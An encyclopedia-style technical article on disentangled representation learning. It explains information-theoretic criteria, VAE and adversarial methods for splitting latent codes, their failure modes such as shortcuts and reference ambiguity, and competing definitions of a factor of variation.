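# Disentangled representation learning: separating the kinds of information in a latent code

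## Latent codes, factors of variation and the goal of separating them

A neural network that works on photographs, speech or text usually turns each input into a list of numbers, called a latent code or representation, and uses it for the rest of its computation. In an ordinary network, the code mixes many kinds of information. No single number holds a speaker's identity or the angle of a head, and changing any one number tends to alter several things. Disentangled representation learning is a branch of machine learning that trains networks to keep each kind of information in its own part of the code, so that a user can read, change or remove that part without disturbing the rest.

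### A photographed face

A grey photograph of a face, 64 pixels on each side, is given to a network as 4,096 brightness values. Far fewer properties determine those values, such as whose face it is, which way the head points and where the light comes from. A property that varies across the data and helps to determine each observation is called a factor of variation. An encoder is a network that maps the photograph to a code of perhaps thirty numbers, and a decoder is a network that maps the code back to a photograph. An autoencoder joins the two and learns to reproduce its input from this short code.

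In a disentangled code for such faces, twenty of the thirty numbers might hold identity, six the pose and four the lighting. When the head turns, only the six pose numbers change. To relight a portrait, one replaces its four lighting numbers with those from another photograph and runs the decoder. If a classifier can identify the person from the four lighting numbers, the code has leakage, which means that part of the code holds information about a factor it was not meant to hold.

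Raw pixels do not separate the factors of variation. Desjardins, Courville and Bengio (2012), in *Disentangling Factors of Variation via Generative Entangling*, pointed out that photographs of two people with the same expression may lie far apart in pixel space, while photographs of one person with two different expressions may lie close together. A program that grouped photographs by pixel distance would therefore mostly group them by person rather than by expression. There may be no fixed weighted sum of the pixels that corrects this, because the effects of the factors do not simply add up. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in their influential survey *Representation Learning*, gave the example of one object casting a shadow on another, which creates the appearance of an edge where no object ends. The shadow of a nose depends on the nose, the angle of the head and the position of the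 lamp together.

Identity, pose and lighting are a convenient choice of factors, but nobody has a rule for choosing them. In *Deep Learning of Representations*, Bengio (2013) wrote that it is "not obvious" what the underlying factors of a dataset are, and suggested that they might be the things one can control separately. For example, one can change the lighting in a portrait without changing the sitter. But pose could also be treated as three factors, one for each axis of head rotation. According to *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025), the strict definition of disentanglement often applies only to toy datasets with factors fixed in advance.

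### Entropy, mutual information and probes

"Information" has an exact meaning in this literature. The entropy of a variable S is the average uncertainty about its value, in bits:

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

The sum runs over the possible values s. If a dataset shows eight people equally often, the entropy of identity is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. The mutual information between a code Z and the variable S is the amount by which knowledge of Z reduces that uncertainty:

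I(Z; S) = H(S) − H(S | Z)

Here H(S | Z) is the average entropy of S that remains once Z is known. A code that always narrows the eight people down to two equally likely ones leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so it carries 2 bits about identity. Mutual information is zero exactly when the two variables are independent.

These quantities let us state what we want from a code. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (2017) defines a code z of an input x as sufficient for a task y when I(z; y) = I(x; y), meaning that encoding loses no information about y. Since the code is computed only from x, it can never contain more information about y than x does. A nuisance n affects the input but carries no information about y, and the code is invariant to n when I(z; n) = 0. If identity and pose are independent in the data, a face code should have a pose block that is sufficient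 for pose and invariant to identity, and an identity block that is sufficient for identity and invariant to pose.

The mutual information between a factor and thirty continuous numbers is hard to compute from a finite sample, so researchers usually train a probe instead. A probe is a classifier or regressor that predicts the factor from the code or one block of it. If the probe succeeds on new photographs, the information is present. H(S) minus the probe's average log loss in bits is a lower bound on I(Z; S), apart from sampling error. A failed probe is much weaker evidence that the information is absent, because a stronger probe might succeed.

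The kind of probe also matters because disentanglement concerns how information is laid out as well as how much of it there is. Bengio described a disentangling representation as one from which a simple transformation, for instance a linear one, can predict the underlying factors, ideally from only a few elements of the code. Pixels fall far short of that standard, even though they contain everything about the face that any encoder could extract from them.

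### The loss of a variational autoencoder

A plain autoencoder has one aim, accurate reconstruction, and may arrange its codes in any way that serves it. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced a version that also controls the distribution of the codes, the variational autoencoder or VAE. Its encoder outputs a distribution q(z|x) over codes in place of a single code: for each coordinate j a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ. Training draws a code from this distribution by computing zⱼ = μⱼ + σⱼεⱼ, where εⱼ is standard Gaussian noise. With the randomness confined to ε, gradients can flow back through μ and σ to the encoder. The decoder then gives a distribution p(x|z) over photographs, and the two networks together minimise

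loss(x) = E[−log p(x|z)] + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

where E averages over the draws of z. The first term is the reconstruction error. For a decoder with Gaussian output of fixed variance it is, up to a scale and a constant, the squared distance between the photograph and its reconstruction. The second term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are the same. The distribution p(z) is the prior, normally a standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1 in every coordinate. In that case the term has a closed form:

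KL = ½ Σ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − ln σⱼ² − 1)

A coordinate with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every photograph adds nothing to the loss, but it carries no information about the photograph. Suppose instead that a coordinate encodes the angle of the head precisely, and for one photograph has μ = 2 and σ = 0.1. It then adds ½(4 + 0.01 + 4.61 − 1), or about 3.8, to the loss. Training will keep that precision only if it lowers the reconstruction error by more than this amount.

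Kingma and Welling showed that minus the loss, which is the sum of these two terms, is a lower bound on log p(x), the log-probability that the model assigns to the photograph, and that the gap between them is the KL divergence of q(z|x) from the true distribution of codes given that photograph. The weight between the two terms is more a matter of choice. *Balancing reconstruction error and Kullback-Leibler divergence in Variational Autoencoders* (2020) explains that this weight can be read as the variance assumed for the decoder's Gaussian. A smaller variance makes each reconstruction error count for more. Neither term contains a separate variable for identity, pose or lighting.

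### Adversarial training

Another way to shape what a network does is to train a second network against it. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, did this to produce realistic data. A generator G turns random noise z into an image, and a discriminator D estimates the probability that an image came from the training data and not from G. They compared the pair to counterfeiters and police. The two networks pull one quantity in opposite directions:

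min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first average is over real images, and the second is over the noise. Training alternates between k steps for D and one step for G, with k = 1 in the original experiments. If p(x) is the density of the data and g(x) is the density of the generator's output, the best discriminator for a fixed generator is p(x) / (p(x) + g(x)), which equals ½ everywhere once the two densities match. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that this match is the game's only optimum.

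Their proof assumes that G and D can be arbitrary functions, and their convergence result assumes that D reaches its best response to G at every step. Neither assumption holds in real training. Early on, D can classify G's crude images as fake with such high confidence that G receives almost no gradient, so in practice G maximises log D(G(z)) instead. If G trains too long without updates to D, it can collapse and produce the same image from many different noise values.

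An adversarial classifier can also help remove a factor from the code. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) trains such a classifier on the encoder's features to predict the domain, meaning which of two data sources an input came from. A gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the classifier passes features forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −1 on the way back, so the update that improves the classifier also makes the features less useful to it. If the classifier predicted identity instead of domain, the same setup would push the encoder to remove information about who the person is from a face code.

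A code trained against an adversary would stop revealing the targeted information to that adversary, but not necessarily to others. *Adversarial Learning of Privacy-Preserving Text Representations for De-Identification of Medical Records* (2019) repeats a warning from Elazar and Goldberg (2018) that an adversary which fails during training may succeed if it keeps training after the encoder is frozen. Separation should therefore be judged by a probe trained on the finished code. Adversaries that judge images can also help with separation, and Mathieu and colleagues (2016) used one when they split a code into a labelled part and a remainder.

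### Factorial codes and bilinear models

Researchers wanted codes with independent parts before deep learning. In *Finding Minimum Entropy Codes*, Barlow, Kaushal and Mitchison (1989) argued that such a code would help an animal learn which events predict food or danger. To learn this, the animal must know how often each event happens overall. If the variables in its sensory representation are independent, it can multiply their separate frequencies to get the frequency of any combination. For example, two features that occur 10% and 20% of the time will occur together 2% of the time, so the animal doesn't have to keep count of the pair.

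Schmidhuber (1992), in *Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization*, turned the idea into a training method for neural networks. A factorial code has statistically independent symbols and allows the input to be reconstructed, so the probability of an input is the product of its symbols' probabilities. Each code unit has a predictor, a small network that estimates the unit's value from all the other units. Training adjusts the predictors to minimise their squared error and the code units to maximise it. The predictors need to be non-linear because a linear predictor cannot detect some relationships, such as when a third unit is 1 exactly when the first two differ. The experiments were toy problems, and Schmidhuber suspected that finding factorial codes might be computationally intractable in general.

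Schmidhuber later argued in *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity* (2019) that this scheme is closely related to generative adversarial networks. The two are clearly similar, but the scheme's predictors work on the code rather than on generated images, which makes them more like the domain classifier with its reversed gradient. Barlow also revised his view, concluding in *Redundancy reduction revisited* (2001) that the original hypothesis had put too much weight on compression and on using few neurons.

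A different line of work began from named factors. Freeman and Tenenbaum (1996), in *Learning bilinear models for two-factor problems in vision*, listed pairs that a vision system may want to disentangle, among them face identity and head pose, or font and letter, and called the two members of a pair style and content. A bilinear model describes style by numbers aᵢ and content by numbers bⱼ, and computes each pixel as

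pixel = Σ wᵢⱼ aᵢ bⱼ

with its own set of weights w. Hold the style fixed and the pixel is a linear function of content; hold the content fixed and it is linear in style. The product lets the factors interact, which a plain sum cannot do, and the model is still simple enough to fit with standard algorithms. Tenenbaum and Freeman (2000), in *Separating Style and Content with Bilinear Models*, reported promising results on three tasks: classifying vowels spoken by different people, extending a font to letters it had not yet shown, and rendering faces under new lighting.

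### Keeping information or discarding it

Bengio and colleagues gave the deep-learning version of the goal. They observed that different factors in data tend to change independently of one another, and that only a few change from one moment to the next. In a video of a person talking, the head turns and the mouth moves, while the person's identity stays the same and the lighting changes little. They proposed that a good representation should follow that structure.

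They then contrasted disentangling with invariance, a goal engineers had pursued for much longer. An invariant feature is insensitive to some kind of variation. Convolutional networks, for instance, pool the responses of one detector at neighbouring positions, often by taking the maximum, so the result hardly changes when the image shifts a little. This helps if position is irrelevant, but it discards the position, and later layers cannot recover it. Desjardins and colleagues applied this point to faces. If a feature responds to one person whatever the expression, and nothing else in the code describes that person's appearance, the code serves well for recognising people but is useless for recognising expressions.

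Disentangling keeps the information that invariance discards. Desjardins and colleagues give a hypothetical example with 25 edge detectors, one for each pairing of five orientations with five colours. One group of five units pools over colour and encodes only orientation, and another group of five pools over orientation and encodes only colour. Each group is invariant to the factor the other encodes, but for a single edge the ten units together still identify the detector that responded. Each block of a disentangled code is therefore invariant to some factors, while the code as a whole keeps the information each block leaves out.

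Bengio and colleagues argued for keeping information that the current task does not need, because it is often hard to know beforehand which factors a task will need, and one set of features may have to serve several tasks that need different ones. For example, a face encoder trained for a door lock can discard head pose, but the same encoder would need head pose to check whether drivers are watching the road. They concluded that the most robust approach is to disentangle as many factors as possible and to discard as little information as is practical. This conclusion appears almost word for word in Desjardins and colleagues and again in Bengio. The three papers share authors, so this is one argument made three times. It is an argument about what is prudent, and none of the papers tests it by comparing invariant and disentangled features across a range of later tasks.

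The advice to discard as little information as possible applies when the later use of the code is unknown. A hospital that wants to share patient notes knows that names must not be recoverable, so it needs to remove that information. For cases where a code has to shrink, Bengio and colleagues guessed that the first directions to remove should be those in which the training data vary least. That seems risky for images of faces, because a sideways glance changes very few pixels but may be exactly the information needed for driver monitoring.

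The survey did not provide a method for reaching this goal. A representation has no training target as obvious as a classifier's, which is to make fewer mistakes on the training data, because it is several steps removed from its eventual use. Bengio and colleagues asked how to translate "disentangles the underlying factors" into a training criterion, and whether anything was necessary beyond maximising likelihood under a good model. They called the question "clearly open". They listed general assumptions that might help, such as that factors change at different speeds or that only a few of them matter for any one input. They also doubted that models which build an image by adding features together could ever be enough, since no sum of a colour feature and a grey pattern yields a coloured pattern.

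## Splitting a code in two with labels and an adversary

Many datasets have class labels but no other annotations. Portraits might be labeled by person, for example, but not by head pose or lighting. In *Disentangling factors of variation in deep representations using adversarial training*, Mathieu, Zhao and colleagues (2016) used such labels to train an autoencoder whose code has two parts. The specified code s should hold whatever the label identifies (here, the person), and the unspecified code z should hold everything else.

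### One training step

A single encoder with two output branches computes both codes. The specified code s is an ordinary vector, while the encoder outputs a Gaussian distribution for z, as in a variational autoencoder. Some earlier models gave the decoder a class number instead of a learned s, so they could not handle people outside the training set. An encoder that computes s from the photograph can produce a code for a new person, though the result may not be accurate.

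Each training step uses three photographs. Two of them, x₁ and x₁′, show the same person, and x₂ shows someone else.

1. The encoder computes s and z for all three.
2. The decoder rebuilds x₁ from its own codes, z₁ and s₁.
3. The decoder rebuilds x₁ again, this time from z₁ and s₁′, the specified code of the other photograph of the same person.
4. The decoder combines z₁ with s₂. This should give the second person in the pose and lighting of x₁. The dataset has no such photograph to compare it with, so a discriminator receives the output together with the second person's label and estimates whether it is a real photograph of that person.

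Step 3 limits what the decoder can take from s. If the head points left in x₁′ and right in x₁, a decoder that read the pose from s₁′ would get x₁ wrong, so it has to read the pose from z₁. Step 4 forces the decoder to read identity from s₂, because z₁ comes from a photograph of someone else.

The full loss adds a discriminator term to the loss of a variational autoencoder:

E[−log p(x₁ | z₁, s)] + KL(q(z₁ | x₁, s) ‖ N(0, I)) + λ L

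Here s is either s₁ or s₁′, and λ is a weight. With D for the discriminator and id₂ for the second person's label, the last term is

L = log D(x₂, id₂) + log(1 − D(Dec(z₁, s₂), id₂))

The discriminator maximises L while the encoder and decoder minimise the whole loss. In the published algorithm, the encoder and decoder instead raise log D on the swapped image, a practical change that Goodfellow and colleagues also made. The algorithm also applies the discriminator to images decoded from s₂ and a random z, although according to the main text this made training unstable and did not improve the images.

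### Why reconstruction alone fails

If z holds a complete description of the photograph and the decoder ignores s, both reconstructions of x₁ are as good as they can be, because replacing s₁ with s₁′ changes nothing. Mathieu and colleagues call this the degenerate solution. The KL term slightly discourages it by penalizing information in z but not in s. But among eight equally common people, identity is only 3 bits, or about 2.1 nats (the units of the loss), which is small compared with the reconstruction error of thousands of pixels.

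The discriminator rules out the degenerate solution, in which the decoder ignores s₂ and returns x₁, because x₁ shows the wrong person for the label id₂. With pose labels, the discriminator would be unnecessary. One could take photographs of two people in the same pose, swap their z codes and train the model to reconstruct both photographs. But pose labels are rare outside controlled settings.

The paper is inconsistent about which code the decoder ignores when training has no adversary. In describing the model, it warns that the decoder could ignore s. In discussing the experiments, it refers back to that description but reports that "the unspecified component is completely ignored". The unspecified component is z, and a decoder that ignored z could not rebuild x₁ from another photograph in a different pose, so the later sentence should probably refer to s. *Disentangling Factors of Variation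 with Cycle-Consistent Variational Auto-Encoders* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2018) also describes the failure as the decoder ignoring s.

### The probe errors

To measure the separation, Mathieu and colleagues trained a probe with 256 hidden units on each code. They used drawings of game characters (Sprites), photographs of toys (NORB) and photographs of 28 people's faces (Extended-YaleB). The probe's error rates on test data were:

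| Probe trained on | Sprites | NORB | Extended-YaleB |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | 59.8% | 79.9% | 96.4% |
| s | 5.2% | 13.5% | 0.08% |
| Chance | 60.7% | 80.0% | 96.4% |

The probe on z does almost no better than guessing, and the probe on s does nearly as well as a classifier trained directly on the images. This is good evidence that s holds the labelled factor, but weaker evidence of separation.

No probe tested whether s contains pose information. Step 3 gives the decoder no reason to use pose information from s, but nothing penalises the encoder for leaving it there, so s could describe the entire photograph without changing the results in the table. The NORB probe is also a weaker test than it seems. The model was trained on the identities of individual toys, but the probe predicted only which of five categories a toy belonged to, so z might still reveal which of several trucks was in the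 photograph.

A single small probe is also weak evidence of what a stronger one would find. Jha and colleagues trained two-layer probes on their own runs of the same model. On Sprites, the probes predicted which of ten broad classes a character belonged to from z with about 12% accuracy, which fits the original result. On handwritten digits (MNIST), for which the original paper gives no probe results, they predicted the digit from a 16-number z with 66.8% accuracy, where chance is about 10%. On rendered images of 15 objects (LineMod), accuracy was 89.2%. Jha and colleagues were proposing a competing method, so they may not have used the best settings for this one. Still, the training scheme evidently does not keep the labelled factor out of z on every dataset.

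They suggested that this happens because the discriminator receives only images, so it cannot tell whether the encoder left identity out of z or the decoder learned to ignore it.

The swapped images looked convincing on digits, sprites and faces. They were worse on NORB, where the model trained on 25 toys and was tested on 25 others. Toys that vary a lot, such as planes, came out badly. A NIPS 2016 reviewer doubted that the experiments showed generalisation to new classes, which was the main advantage of a learned s over a class number. The published paper does report good swaps for sprites the model had never seen.

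### The shortcut problem and the size of z

Szabó, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Challenges in Disentangling Independent Factors of Variation*, studied the same design and named its degenerate solution the shortcut problem. They worked mainly with rendered images of cars from ShapeNet, a library of 3D models. In the notation above, s should hold the car type and z the viewpoint. The only labels needed for training are which pairs of images show the same car. The discriminator also takes pairs as input. A real pair is two views of one car, and a fake pair is a real view plus an image decoded from that car's s and another image's z. The same discriminator is used for every car, whereas the discriminator of Mathieu and colleagues needs more parameters for each new class.

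A small z prevents the shortcut because a complete description of the image does not fit in it. Szabó and colleagues tested z with 2, 16 and 128 numbers, keeping s at 1,024. When they trained on reconstruction alone, the transfer of car type got worse as z grew, but with the discriminator added, the images were equally good at all three sizes. One could also search for the right size of z by trial and error, but this is slow and the answer depends on the data.

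They also argued that a perfect discriminator rules out the shortcut entirely. Both images in a real pair show the same car, so at the optimum both images in a fake pair must too. The z in a fake pair comes from an unrelated image, so the car type can only come from s.

This proves that the decoder uses s, but not that z is free of the car type. Although this model produced good swapped images, the probes of Jha and colleagues recovered the class from its z with at least 96% accuracy on MNIST and over 99% on Sprites and LineMod.

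### Two cars with mirrored angles

Even a code with no leakage and no shortcut can fail. Suppose there are two car types, c = 0 and c = 1, equally common, and the viewpoint v is an angle spread evenly between −180° and 180°, independently of the car. Szabó and colleagues consider an encoder that outputs

s = c and z = v(2c − 1)

For car 1, z is the angle. For car 0, it is the angle with its sign reversed. This encoder passes every test in the training procedure:

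- **Reconstruction.** The decoder can compute v = z(2s − 1), because (2c − 1)² = 1, and then render the car correctly. Taking s from another image of the same car makes no difference, since s is the same number.
- **Leakage.** The angles are symmetric around zero, so z has the same even spread for both cars and carries no information about which car it came from.
- **The discriminator.** Take z from a picture of car 1 at 30° and s from a picture of car 0. The decoder renders car 0 at −30°. Over the whole dataset, these swapped images show car 0 evenly from all angles, exactly as the real images do.

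But the output should have shown car 0 at 30°, so the viewpoint did not transfer. Szabó and colleagues call this the reference ambiguity, because each car has its own frame of reference for the angle. No amount of data removes it, because the mirrored code fits the data as well as the correct one.

The same trick works against the loss of Mathieu and colleagues, because its KL term contains the mean of z only as a square and so does not change when the sign is reversed. An identity probe on z would not reveal the problem either. A viewpoint probe would, since it could recover the size of the angle from z but not its direction. However, training that probe requires viewpoint labels, which the method was supposed to do without.

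Szabó and colleagues state the result more generally, for any case where at least two viewpoints are equally likely. Their printed proof seems to contain an error, because it maps both viewpoints of any given car to the same code, and no decoder could then tell them apart. The proof can be fixed by swapping the two viewpoints for half of the cars and leaving them unchanged for the other half.

The ambiguity was less common in experiments than the proof might suggest. With about 3,000 training cars on white backgrounds, the viewpoint transferred correctly in every model they tried. When they placed random ImageNet photographs behind the cars, some swapped images had the wrong viewpoint, though most were still right. They thought the greater complexity of the images might have caused the errors.

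The networks' preference for smooth functions probably helps in the simple case. Among thousands of similar cars, a mirrored code would have to give two nearly identical cars opposite angle conventions, and a network will not easily learn such a jump. This inductive bias does not guarantee that the network recovers the factors. Later work on learning from pairs looks for extra information that makes their recovery provable.

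### Mixing many parts and closing the cycle

Hu, Szabó and colleagues (2017), in *Disentangling Factors of Variation by Mixing Them*, extended swapping to eight parts and dropped the labels. Their procedure encodes two random images, x₁ and x₂, and picks each of the eight parts at random from one or the other. The decoder turns the mixture into a new image, x₃, which the encoder then encodes. From the code of x₃, the procedure keeps the parts that originally came from x₁, takes the rest from the original code of x₁, and decodes the combination. The result should be x₁. This works only if the parts from x₁ can be recovered from x₃ without being altered by the parts from x₂.

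A discriminator tests whether x₃ looks realistic, but a code with all its information in one part would still pass. Hu and colleagues therefore added a classifier that takes the three images and predicts which image supplied each part, so every part needs to have a visible effect.

They tested each part of the code by using it to search for similar sprites and measuring how often the matches shared a given attribute. Mean average precision was 0.46 for a plain autoencoder and 0.62 with mixing. Adding only the classifier to mixing lowered it to 0.56, because the model produced visual artefacts in place of meaningful attributes, and adding only the discriminator lowered it to 0.51. Adding both raised it to 0.70, although one part still encoded both pose and arm colour, and another both skin colour and hairstyle. On photographs of celebrities (CelebA), linear classifiers predicted attributes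 from the whole code with an average accuracy of 79.5% or 81.7%, depending on the discriminator, compared with 81.5% for a plain variational autoencoder.

*Dual Swap Disentangling* (2018) uses pairs of images that share one known attribute. It swaps only the part of the code reserved for that attribute and requires the decoder to reconstruct both original images. This applies step 3 above to a code with many parts, and it has the same weakness. The swap makes any other information in the reserved part useless to the decoder, but the other parts can still keep a copy of the attribute.

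Jha and colleagues tried to close that gap by training the encoder directly, without a discriminator. Half of their method is the familiar exchange of s between two images of one class. The other half, the reverse cycle, draws a random z and decodes it twice, with specified codes s₁ and s₂ from two unrelated images. The encoder then computes z from each output, and the loss is the distance between the two results:

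‖z(Dec(z, s₁)) − z(Dec(z, s₂))‖₁

If z contained information about the class, the two results would differ. Only the encoder learns from this loss, so the decoder cannot reduce it by changing the images. With 16-number codes, probe accuracy on z fell to 17.6% on MNIST, compared with 66.8% for the model of Mathieu and colleagues. On LineMod, it fell from 89.2% to 57.2%, still far above the 6.7% expected from guessing among 15 objects.

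The reverse cycle does not prevent the reference ambiguity. In the two-car example, decoding z = 30° gives car 1 at 30° and car 0 at −30°, and the mirrored encoder maps both back to 30°, so the loss is zero.

Other researchers applied the adversary to the code instead of the image. *A Two-Step Disentanglement Method* (2017) first trains the encoder for s and freezes it. It then trains the encoder for z and the decoder to reconstruct the input while making an adversary fail to predict the label from z. This method is close to the domain classifier with its reversed gradient and overlaps with methods for deleting an attribute.

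Gabbay and Hoshen (2019), in *Demystifying Inter-Class Disentanglement*, attributed part of the problem to the encoder. Their method, LORD, optimises the codes of the training images directly as free parameters, with added noise as a regulariser. They reported better separation than adversarial and non-adversarial methods with the same supervision. *An Image is Worth More Than a Thousand Words* (2021) tested a related method with linear probes, which almost always recovered less about the labelled attributes from its residual code, the counterpart of z, than from a competitor's. The competitor's code sometimes kept more of the information that a residual code is supposed to hold, so part of the difference may be a trade-off between removing information about the labelled attributes and keeping the rest.

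### A Gaussian code that reveals the class

The models of Mathieu and colleagues and Jha and colleagues have a KL term that pulls z towards a standard Gaussian, but a good match does not show that z holds no class information, as Bach, Nguyen Hong and Do (2026) show in *Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling*. If z is a single number drawn from a standard Gaussian, and the class is 0 when z is negative and 1 when it is positive, then z matches the Gaussian exactly and its sign still determines the class.

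They found the same thing in trained models. In a model with separate class and style codes, trained on MNIST, the style code as a whole was close to Gaussian, but a linear probe recovered the digit from it with 100% accuracy. When they combined the class code of one digit with the style code of another, an independent classifier assigned 96.5% of the outputs to the digit that had supplied the style. The model had the shortcut problem even though its reconstructions were excellent and its class code reached 99% clustering accuracy.

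Bach and colleagues also worked out what is necessary for one to choose a class, draw a random style and get a correct image. The mismatch between the code pairs seen in training and the pairs used for generation is a sum of four terms, none of which can be negative:

KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)) + I(z; y) + E[KL(q(s|y) ‖ p(s|y))] + I(s; z | y)

Here y is the class, p denotes the priors, and q denotes the distributions of the encoder's codes. The usual check on the style code covers only the first term. The second term is leakage, and the last is dependence between the two codes within a class, for instance if heavier strokes go with a different s among images of the digit 7. Four remedies for leakage cut the probe's accuracy to between 21% and 46%, but left the measure of the last term almost unchanged. Gradient reversal was the most effective at reducing the probe's accuracy.

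Generation can also improve without any separation. Drawing the style code z from a distribution fitted to each digit raised the share of images showing the requested digit from 16% to 97%. The code still leaked class information, but the sampled style now matched the requested digit. On small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), the same method reached only 41%.

Grids of swapped images remain a common test. *CLEAR* (2025), for example, follows the swapping protocol of Mathieu and colleagues. A grid shows which code the decoder uses, and a probe shows what each code contains. The experiments with cars by Szabó and colleagues and with digits by Bach and colleagues are good reasons to report both.

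### DisCoVR

Slavutsky, Beker and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Learning of Disentangled Representations*, apply the two-part design to data gathered under several conditions, such as cells with and without a drug. Their method, DisCoVR, has a code z for what the conditions share and a code w, the counterpart of s, for what is specific to a condition y. The encoders and decoders maximise

E[log p(x|z)] + E[log p(x|z,w)] − E[log g(y|z)] − α₁ KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) − α₂ KL(q(w|x,y) ‖ p(w|y))

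while a classifier g, which tries to predict the condition from z, minimises it. The weights α₁ and α₂ set the strength of the two KL penalties.

The first term is unusual in that one decoder has to reconstruct the input from z alone. This prevents z from carrying no information about the input, a weakness that Slavutsky and colleagues identify in an earlier model. A second decoder uses both codes. For each condition, the prior for w is a Gaussian centred on the average z for that condition. If z holds no information about the condition, the averages are the same for all conditions.

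In practice the classifier is applied to the reconstruction made from z rather than to z itself. Slavutsky and colleagues found that a classifier on z gave similar results but needed much more tuning. Like any adversary trained only on outputs, a classifier on reconstructions can miss information in z that the decoder leaves out of the reconstruction.

They prove that the game between encoders and classifier has a unique solution, assuming that the decoders are fixed and that the permitted code distributions form a convex set. The Gaussians they use do not form a convex set, because a mixture of two Gaussians is generally not Gaussian. Because the decoders are fixed, the theorem also does not rule out a mirrored encoder paired with a mirrored decoder. Reconstructing from z alone may help prevent this, though none of their experiments tests it. Under a mirrored code, the best single image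 for a given z is a blend of two cars at opposite angles, which will usually be further from both originals than a blend of two cars at the same angle.

On photographs of people with and without glasses, the decoder that receives only z drew faint, half-formed glasses on every face, as expected if z does not record whether the person wears them. DisCoVR had the lowest estimated mutual information between the two codes, at 0.030, compared with 0.048 for the next best of six alternatives. Its reconstructions were slightly worse than those of the best competitors, and each pass through the data took 110 seconds, compared with 44 to 75 for the others.

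The biological test used 13,999 blood cells from eight lupus patients. About half the cells had been stimulated with interferon-β, a signalling protein. Slavutsky and colleagues clustered the codes and scored the agreement with known labels from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). Clusters of DisCoVR's z scored 0.716 for cell type and 0.002 for stimulation. An earlier model with an adversary removed information about stimulation equally well but scored only 0.406 for cell type. Without its adversary, that model scored 0.702 for cell type and 0.187 for stimulation. DisCoVR avoided most of that trade-off. Its w scored 0.906 for stimulation, a little below the w of several competitors, the best of which scored 0.949.

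The result depends on the adversary's weight. On a synthetic spiral with noisy labels, weights of 0, 2 and 4 left all the measurable label information in z and none in w. A weight of 6 moved most of it to w, and a weight of 8, the value used in the paper, moved all of it.

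## What counts as a separate factor

In the two-part codes above, the labels determined what counted as a factor. A code with more parts, or one learned without labels, needs a definition of a factor. Researchers have proposed several, which differ even on what counts as a factor in the position and colour of a single ball.

### One change, one coordinate

Most work relies on an informal definition that grew out of the survey by Bengio and colleagues. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Disentangled Representation Learning* as requiring each latent variable to respond to one factor and stay nearly constant when the others change. For a coloured ball on a board, one number in the code should change with the ball's horizontal position, another with its vertical position, and a third with its colour.

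Zhang and Sugiyama (2023), in *A Category-theoretical Meta-analysis of Definitions of Disentanglement*, compared the formal versions of this idea and concluded that two properties are essential. Write y₁, …, yₙ for the factors and z₁, …, zₙ for the parts of the code. The code is modular if each part depends only on its own factor:

zᵢ = mᵢ(yᵢ)

A code is explicit if some function recovers all the factors from the whole code. Neither modularity nor explicitness is enough alone. A code that is the same for every image is modular but carries no information about the factors. The code (x + y, x − y) for the ball's position is explicit, because one can solve for x and y, but moving the ball sideways changes both numbers, so the code is not modular.

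Zhang and Sugiyama prove that when a code has both properties, one can recover each factor from its own part alone. The converse is false, because one can also do this when every part holds a copy of all the factors and none of them are separated. The specified code in the previous section may have had this fault, since nobody probed it for pose. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) also defines a partial version of the property, in which several factors may share a part as long as no factor affects two parts. A code with one block for position and another for colour would qualify.

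All of this assumes a list of factors, and even the ball has several possible lists. Suppose it lies 3 units to the right of a corner and 4 units above it. If it moves 1 unit to the right, x changes and y does not. But we could also describe its position by its distance from the corner and its angle, and then the same move changes both numbers, from 5 to 5.66 and from 53° to 45°. Pushing the ball directly away from the corner changes both x and y, but it changes only the distance and not the angle. Axes turned by 45° give a third description, in which diagonal moves change only one number.

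Colour has the same problem. An orange pixel might have red 255, green 128 and blue 0. Halving its brightness changes both red and green but leaves hue and saturation the same. Raising blue to 128 leaves red and green the same but shifts the hue from 30° to 0° and halves the saturation. A code that separates red, green and blue perfectly could therefore fail a test based on hue, saturation and brightness, and vice versa.

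### Independent coordinates

A second definition seems to avoid the need for a list. It calls a code disentangled if its coordinates are statistically independent over the whole dataset:

q(z) = q(z₁) q(z₂) … q(zₙ)

According to Emile Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders*, this is what the word typically means in the literature. (Emile Mathieu is a different person from Michael Mathieu, the first author of the 2016 paper on labels and an adversary.)

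If the ball is equally likely to be anywhere on a square board, x and y are independent. The diagonal coordinates are dependent, because a ball at the end of one diagonal can have only one position along the other. So by this definition, the factors are x and y. On a round board, x and y are dependent, because a ball at the extreme right must be halfway up, but the distance from the centre and the angle are independent. The ball moves in the same way on both boards, but the definition gives different factors because the edge has a different shape. If the positions follow a round Gaussian distribution, the coordinates along any pair of perpendicular axes are independent. This is a simple case of a general problem that a later section discusses.

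Independence also fails as a criterion when separate things tend to occur together. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a fork and a knife. Seeing one on a table makes the other more likely, but we might still want a code to represent them separately. This weakness is easy to miss in experiments because, as Emile Mathieu and colleagues point out, the usual synthetic test datasets have factors that are independent by construction.

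### Symmetries of a ball on a board

In *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018) proposed defining factors through transformations. Moving a ball or changing its colour alters some of its properties and leaves others unchanged, and they argued that a code should have the same structure.

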